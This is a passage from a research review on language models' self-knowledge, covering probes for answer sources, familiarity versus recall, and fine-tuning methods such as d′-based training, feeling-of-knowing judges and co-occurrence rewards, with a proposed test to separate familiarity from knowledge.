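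When both the passage and the model's memory could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. This suggests that the probe detects more than whether the model has stored a fact. But we have no independent record of which source the model used in these cases, so we can't tell how many of its attributions were correct. On prompts that contradicted facts the models had stored, where the answer revealed the source, the probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81.

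Using the wrong source made errors more likely. Errors rose by up to about 70% when models relied on a misleading passage instead of memory, and by about 30% when they relied on memory but needed the passage. Using the right source doesn't guarantee a true answer, though. If a model repeats a myth from its training data, the probe should correctly attribute the answer to memory, even though the answer is false.

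The probe therefore provides only partial source monitoring. It can distinguish information in the prompt from information learned in training, but it cannot identify which training document the information came from, or even whether the source was an encyclopedia or a conspiracy forum. People have a similar problem when they forget where they read a claim.

A researcher may be able to read a signal that the model cannot use. In the reality-monitoring experiments, models often failed to identify whether they or the user had produced a word. Brink and colleagues show that hidden states contain information about an answer's source, but they do not show that a model could report this information or would use it to discount an unreliable source.

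### How far the comparison with people goes

A model's recognition signal most closely parallels human familiarity. Exposure seems to strengthen the signal, and in some models it varies in degree, as many psychologists think familiarity does. Claude can also recognize Karpathy's name without knowing which papers he wrote, just as people can recognize Napoleon's name without knowing who his dentist was.

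But people can find something familiar without knowing anything else about it. The passenger in Mandler's example could recognise the butcher's face without recalling who he was. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known only if the model could state at least two facts about it, so the features they found may respond to the availability of facts rather than to exposure. To test this, a researcher could train a model on a name that appears often in lists but never with any information, much as Jacoby and colleagues had students read the name Sebastian Weisdorf. If the "known" features became active on that name, they would be responding to exposure alone.

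The comparison with recollection is weaker, because recollection retrieves details of an earlier encounter. A model that correctly gives someone's date of birth retrieves only a fact, which is closer to how a person knows that Paris is in France. The signals that Cheang and colleagues measured are therefore signs of factual recall rather than recollection in the psychologist's sense.

Recollection can correct the errors that familiarity causes, as it did in the false-fame experiments. In a model's associated errors, however, retrieval supplies the wrong answer. Correcting it would take further information, such as a conflicting fact or a memory that the source was unreliable, and none of these experiments identified a signal that provides it.

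The steering experiments also measured refusals and invented answers rather than judgements of truth. A closer test of the illusory truth effect would strengthen the "known" direction while a model rates how true it finds true and false statements about the same person. If truth ratings rose for both kinds of statement but ratings of how interesting they were did not, the signal would be affecting the model's judgements of truth. If the model only became more willing to give a rating, that would be further evidence that recognition affects whether a model answers, not what it accepts as true.

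## Training models to judge what they know

A model that answers because it recognises a name will go wrong whenever it knows the name but not the fact. Developers can try to correct this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, with rewards for judging accurately whether it can answer. But models tend to know more about subjects that appear often in their training data, so a model could improve its judgement just by relying on familiarity more consistently.

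### Rewarding accurate self-reports

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put trivia questions to models in two separate conversations. In one, the model answered a question such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" In the other, it said only whether it knew the answer. If self-reports are scored by how often they match whether the model answered correctly, a model that is usually right can score well by always claiming to know. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.7%, but it would have scored 92.7% by always saying "yes", because it answered that many questions correctly.

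Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model claims to know the answer when it gets the question right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it claims this when it gets the question wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that claims knowledge equally often whether it is right or wrong has a d′ of 0. Gemini's published results imply a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 88%, which gives a d′ of only 0.68.

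To train a model, the researchers made 32 copies with small random changes to the weights and tested each copy on 256 questions. A copy earned one point for each right answer and one for each self-report that matched the result. The researchers then moved the original weights towards the changes that had scored best, and repeated the whole process 750 times. When they rewarded only the self-reports, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything, which is the opposite of the guessing that Kalai and colleagues blame on common tests.

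The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The rates follow from the accuracy and error figures that Park and colleagues report.

| Model | Claimed to know when right | Claimed to know when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 1.5B, trained | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |
| 3B, original | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| 3B, trained | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| 7B, original | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
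| 7B, trained | 81% | 47% | 0.94 |

A higher d′ doesn't guarantee fewer false claims to knowledge. The smallest model improved by making fewer such claims, but the largest began claiming knowledge more often in general, so its false-alarm rate nearly doubled even though its d′ rose.

Other methods helped the smallest model less. A standard form of reinforcement learning raised its d′ to 0.70, and training on "yes" and "no" labels raised its d′ to 0.40. Training for calibration cut its calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised d′ only to 0.43. As with Ni and colleagues' popularity-based correction, the model became much better calibrated without getting much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

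The training used one set of English trivia questions, but d′ also rose on three other sets. The smallest model improved from 0.30 to 1.12 on one of them and from 0.39 to 0.66 on another. Its gains in Chinese, Korean and Spanish were smaller, between 0.14 and 0.21.

Park and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity in a further experiment. They taught the smallest model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They argue that familiarity can't explain this, because the model had no earlier knowledge of the events and had never had to say whether it knew the answers.

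However, the model had seen some of the questions while learning the answers. Its accuracy of about 51% suggests that the test included both the half it had learned and the half it hadn't. If so, a model that said "yes" whenever it recognised a question would have done well. A stricter experiment would show the model some of the remaining questions many times without their answers, so that it would recognise them but still not know the answers.

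### How new facts disturb old ones

Fine-tuning can also change what a model can answer. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, then used half of that group in the later fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing.

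The comparison model was trained to answer questions only about people whose facts it had already learned. For each of four other versions, the researchers replaced one type of fact, such as subjects of study, with facts about people who were not in the model's earlier training data. They then tested all the versions on people left out of the question training. Every version had already learned the tested facts, but the four altered versions were less than half as accurate as the comparison model on the type of fact that had been replaced. They were also less accurate on other types of fact and on questions about the real world.

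The damage was much smaller when the training data still included some known facts of the same type. It also depended on wording. In a related experiment with reasoning problems, the researchers trained the model on unfamiliar facts in one problem format and then tested it on variations:

| Wording compared with the training problem | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 19% drop | 17% drop |
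| Different | 7% drop | 6% drop |

Errors therefore spread mainly to problems that looked like the training problem, whether or not they meant the same thing.

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model attended less to the person's name when producing an answer, and presumably relied more on the rest of the question. Penalizing changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the errors, which suggests these changes were part of the cause.

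The researchers also found that they could largely fix this by saving known facts for the last fifth of training, which brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same data together worked less well. The fix also helped with types of fact that the final batch didn't cover, so the model had probably kept much of the old information but become worse at retrieving it.

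This study measured accuracy rather than confidence, but it gives a reason to expect problems with self-knowledge. If training on one set of facts makes a model worse at recalling others, its earlier judgements about what it knows may no longer be accurate.

### Updating the feeling of knowing

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' judgements keep up with such changes. They asked "Can you answer this question correctly?" and computed

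J = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to each reply. They borrow the term "feeling of knowing" from psychology but use it only for this judgement. They score J by its AUC, comparing questions the model gets right with those it gets wrong.

Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts raised accuracy in all seven models tested but lowered the AUC in six. In a larger experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 5,000 trivia questions and tested on 1,000 others. Accuracy on the new questions fell from 67% to 55%, and the AUC fell from 0.688 to 0.519, close to chance. Repeated runs with different settings gave an average AUC of 0.627, so the size of the AUC drop depends on the training settings.

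Their alternative has three stages:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each question. A program replaces only the wrong part of each incorrect answer, and the model trains on the answer words alone. The researchers save copies of the model as it learns.
2. They check which questions each saved copy can answer. They then train a separate set of added weights to predict this, so that the right judgement for the same question can change from "no" to "yes" as the model learns.
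3. Reinforcement learning trains the model to reason briefly, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain what it lacks. The largest penalty is for claiming to be able to answer a question beyond its knowledge and then getting it wrong.

The table gives results on the 1,000 questions that training left out.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC of J | Judged that it could answer when wrong | Judged that it couldn't when right |
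|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68% | 12% |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60% | 28% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 48% | 19% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43% | 18% |

Most of the improvement in AUC came from the second stage. But EliCal, an existing add-on for training confidence, gave the original model an AUC of 0.810, though it lowered accuracy to 62%. The new method's advantage is that it keeps the judgement useful while the model's knowledge changes.

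The judge also needs retraining after each change to the model. Fu and colleagues added facts to a model in three rounds and compared a judge trained once with one retrained each time. The first judge's AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while the second's stayed near 0.80. By the third round, the outdated judge approved 75% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 20% for the retrained one. A judge that directly detected whether an answer was available shouldn't go out of date so easily.

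The first of two further tests examined what the trained judgement (J) responds to, using 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. J averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when the model nearly always gave the same one. The overall rank correlation between consistency and J was weak (0.24), and only 31 questions were in the most consistent group. Even so, a strong wrong association seems to raise J much as a correct one would.

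In the second test, they placed words or sentences before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Related and correct sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Related but incorrect sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

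Related words raised both J and accuracy, so some of this sensitivity was useful. But incorrect sentences produced the highest J and the lowest accuracy. One possible reason is that they could supply a wrong answer, while the filter stopped correct sentences from supplying the right one. Unrelated text lowered J sharply, while accuracy rose slightly.

The judgement therefore doesn't distinguish familiarity with a question from access to its answer. It resembles the human feeling of knowing. Reder and Ritter found that this feeling depends on whether the terms in a question are familiar, and Koriat found that it depends on how much information comes to mind. Fu and colleagues did not run these two tests on the untrained model, so they can't tell whether training created this sensitivity or left it in place.

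### Rewarding co-occurrence

*Beyond Math and Code* takes the opposite approach and uses a familiarity signal as the reward. In this work, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, introduce a method called CorVer. For each sentence a model writes, a small program picks out a subject and an object, then counts how often their main words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The count determines the sentence's reward:

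| Count | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

The whole response also earns 2 points for a correct final answer or loses 1 for a wrong one. Format and length change the reward by a smaller amount. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and training makes the text that earned higher rewards more likely. After training, the model answers without access to the counts.

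In a manual check of 700 sentences, those with higher counts were more often correct: 81% of sentences with a count of at least 20 were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero. CorVer raised accuracy for all six models on all five sets of questions. On questions about entities of varying popularity, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 26.3%, but only to 20.1% without the co-occurrence reward.

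Across the six models, the average gain was 12.3 percentage points for the most popular quarter of entities and between 5.2 and 7.6 points for the other three. The gain didn't rise steadily with popularity, since the least popular quarter gained 7.0 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that the reward strengthens correct associations for popular entities and discourages invented ones for obscure entities.

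The risk is that the reward ignores how the subject and object are related. "People use only 10% of their brains" and "People do not use only 10% of their brains" could produce the same pair and therefore the same reward. A page that debunks the myth also adds to the pair's count. The reward for a correct final answer is much larger and should usually prevent the model from learning a myth as its answer to a training question. But it applies equally to every sentence in a response, so when the answer is correct, a false sentence in the reasoning is rewarded too, and the count may even favour that sentence.

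The researchers acknowledge that their method can reward false claims about familiar entities, and 19% of the sentences in their highest-count group were incorrect. Their closest test of this problem is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The six models gained an average of 9.6 points on it. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 46.8% with the co-occurrence reward and 40.5% without it. This is evidence that the reward doesn't generally push models towards misconceptions.

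But it isn't a direct test of the risk. The main experiments don't count how often each misconception appears in Wikipedia or compare common falsehoods with rare ones. The scoring also compares the words of an answer with lists of correct and incorrect answers, so a change in style could affect the result. CorVer trains models to answer more accurately, but that doesn't necessarily make them more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones.

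### When measures of confidence disagree

Even when training improves one measure of confidence, others may not follow. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models short factual questions and then sent a follow-up message that repeated the question, agreed with the answer, or said it was wrong and offered another. Tran measured confidence in four ways:

- the confidence that the model stated;
- the likelihood of the words in its answer;
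- the probability that it gave to its answer being true when asked to choose between "true" and "false";
- the score of a probe trained to predict from hidden states whether the model's first answers were correct.

In Qwen2.5-7B, these measures often moved in different directions within the same conversation. Stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved, but the likelihood of the answer often rose. The probability of "true" hardly changed when the user repeated the question or agreed. But when a user's false suggestion led the model to abandon a correct answer, this probability fell by an average of 0.85, which means the model would then classify its new answer as false.

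The probe's score rose when the model switched to a correct answer, but also when it kept a wrong one. It rose for 79 of the 80 questions that the model still got wrong after a repeat. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether an answer persists more than whether it is true. On questions that the probe hadn't trained on, this result held for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models. Results from Llama 3 8B gave it some support. The study is therefore better evidence that the measures can disagree than that probes generally detect persistence.

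Training can bring some measures closer together. After Park and colleagues trained the 3B model, it was also better at choosing when to reply "I don't know", although the training had never used that instruction. Its choices matched its knowledge on 78% of questions, up from 60%. But both measures depend on the model's replies, and the researchers didn't test whether a probe of its hidden states would match them.

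### A test that separates familiarity from knowledge

Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 claims, and 80% of the familiar claims and 20% of the unfamiliar ones are true. Before training, the model accepts 70% of familiar claims and 30% of unfamiliar ones. One kind of training teaches it to accept every familiar claim and reject every unfamiliar one. Another teaches it to use its knowledge, which gives the right verdict on 80% of claims of every kind. The table shows the share of verdicts that would be right.

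| Kind of claim | Number | Before training | Familiarity training | Knowledge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and true | 400 | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Familiar and false | 100 | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar and true | 100 | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar and false | 400 | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 62% | 80% | 80% |

Both kinds of training raise accuracy from 62% to 80% and d′ from 0.61 to 1.68, counting "true" verdicts on true claims as hits and "true" verdicts on false claims as false alarms. If each trained model reports 80% confidence in every verdict, both are perfectly calibrated. Testing them on new claims doesn't help tell them apart if familiarity predicts truth in the same way among those claims.

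The difference appears on familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths, where familiarity training reduces accuracy from 30% to zero and knowledge training raises it to 80%. The test also needs familiar truths and unfamiliar falsehoods, because otherwise a model could pass by treating familiarity as a sign of falsehood, as people did when Unkelbach taught them to reverse the usual link between fluency and truth.

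Researchers could build such a test with invented people like those in the study by Dang and colleagues. A few training documents might state that Darreus Hsiao studied dentistry, while hundreds of quiz pages contain the unanswered question of whether he studied law. "Darreus Hsiao studied law" would then be a familiar falsehood. A fact about another person that appeared in a few documents but no quizzes would be an unfamiliar truth. Other people would supply familiar truths and unfamiliar falsehoods. Researchers could then control exposure to a claim separately from the evidence for it, as in the source-label experiments.

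Before the self-knowledge training, they would check that the model can recall the correct facts, because an unfamiliar truth it never learned would test only guessing. They would also leave all the test people out of that training and report accuracy separately for each kind of claim. They would again use interest ratings as a control, and they would measure both hidden states and stated confidence to see whether both had changed.

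The main experiments by Park and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues don't include this test. The closest result is that the trained model gave a high J to questions it consistently answered wrongly. This suggests the model might do badly on familiar falsehoods, although the researchers measured how consistent those answers were, not how often they appeared in its training data.
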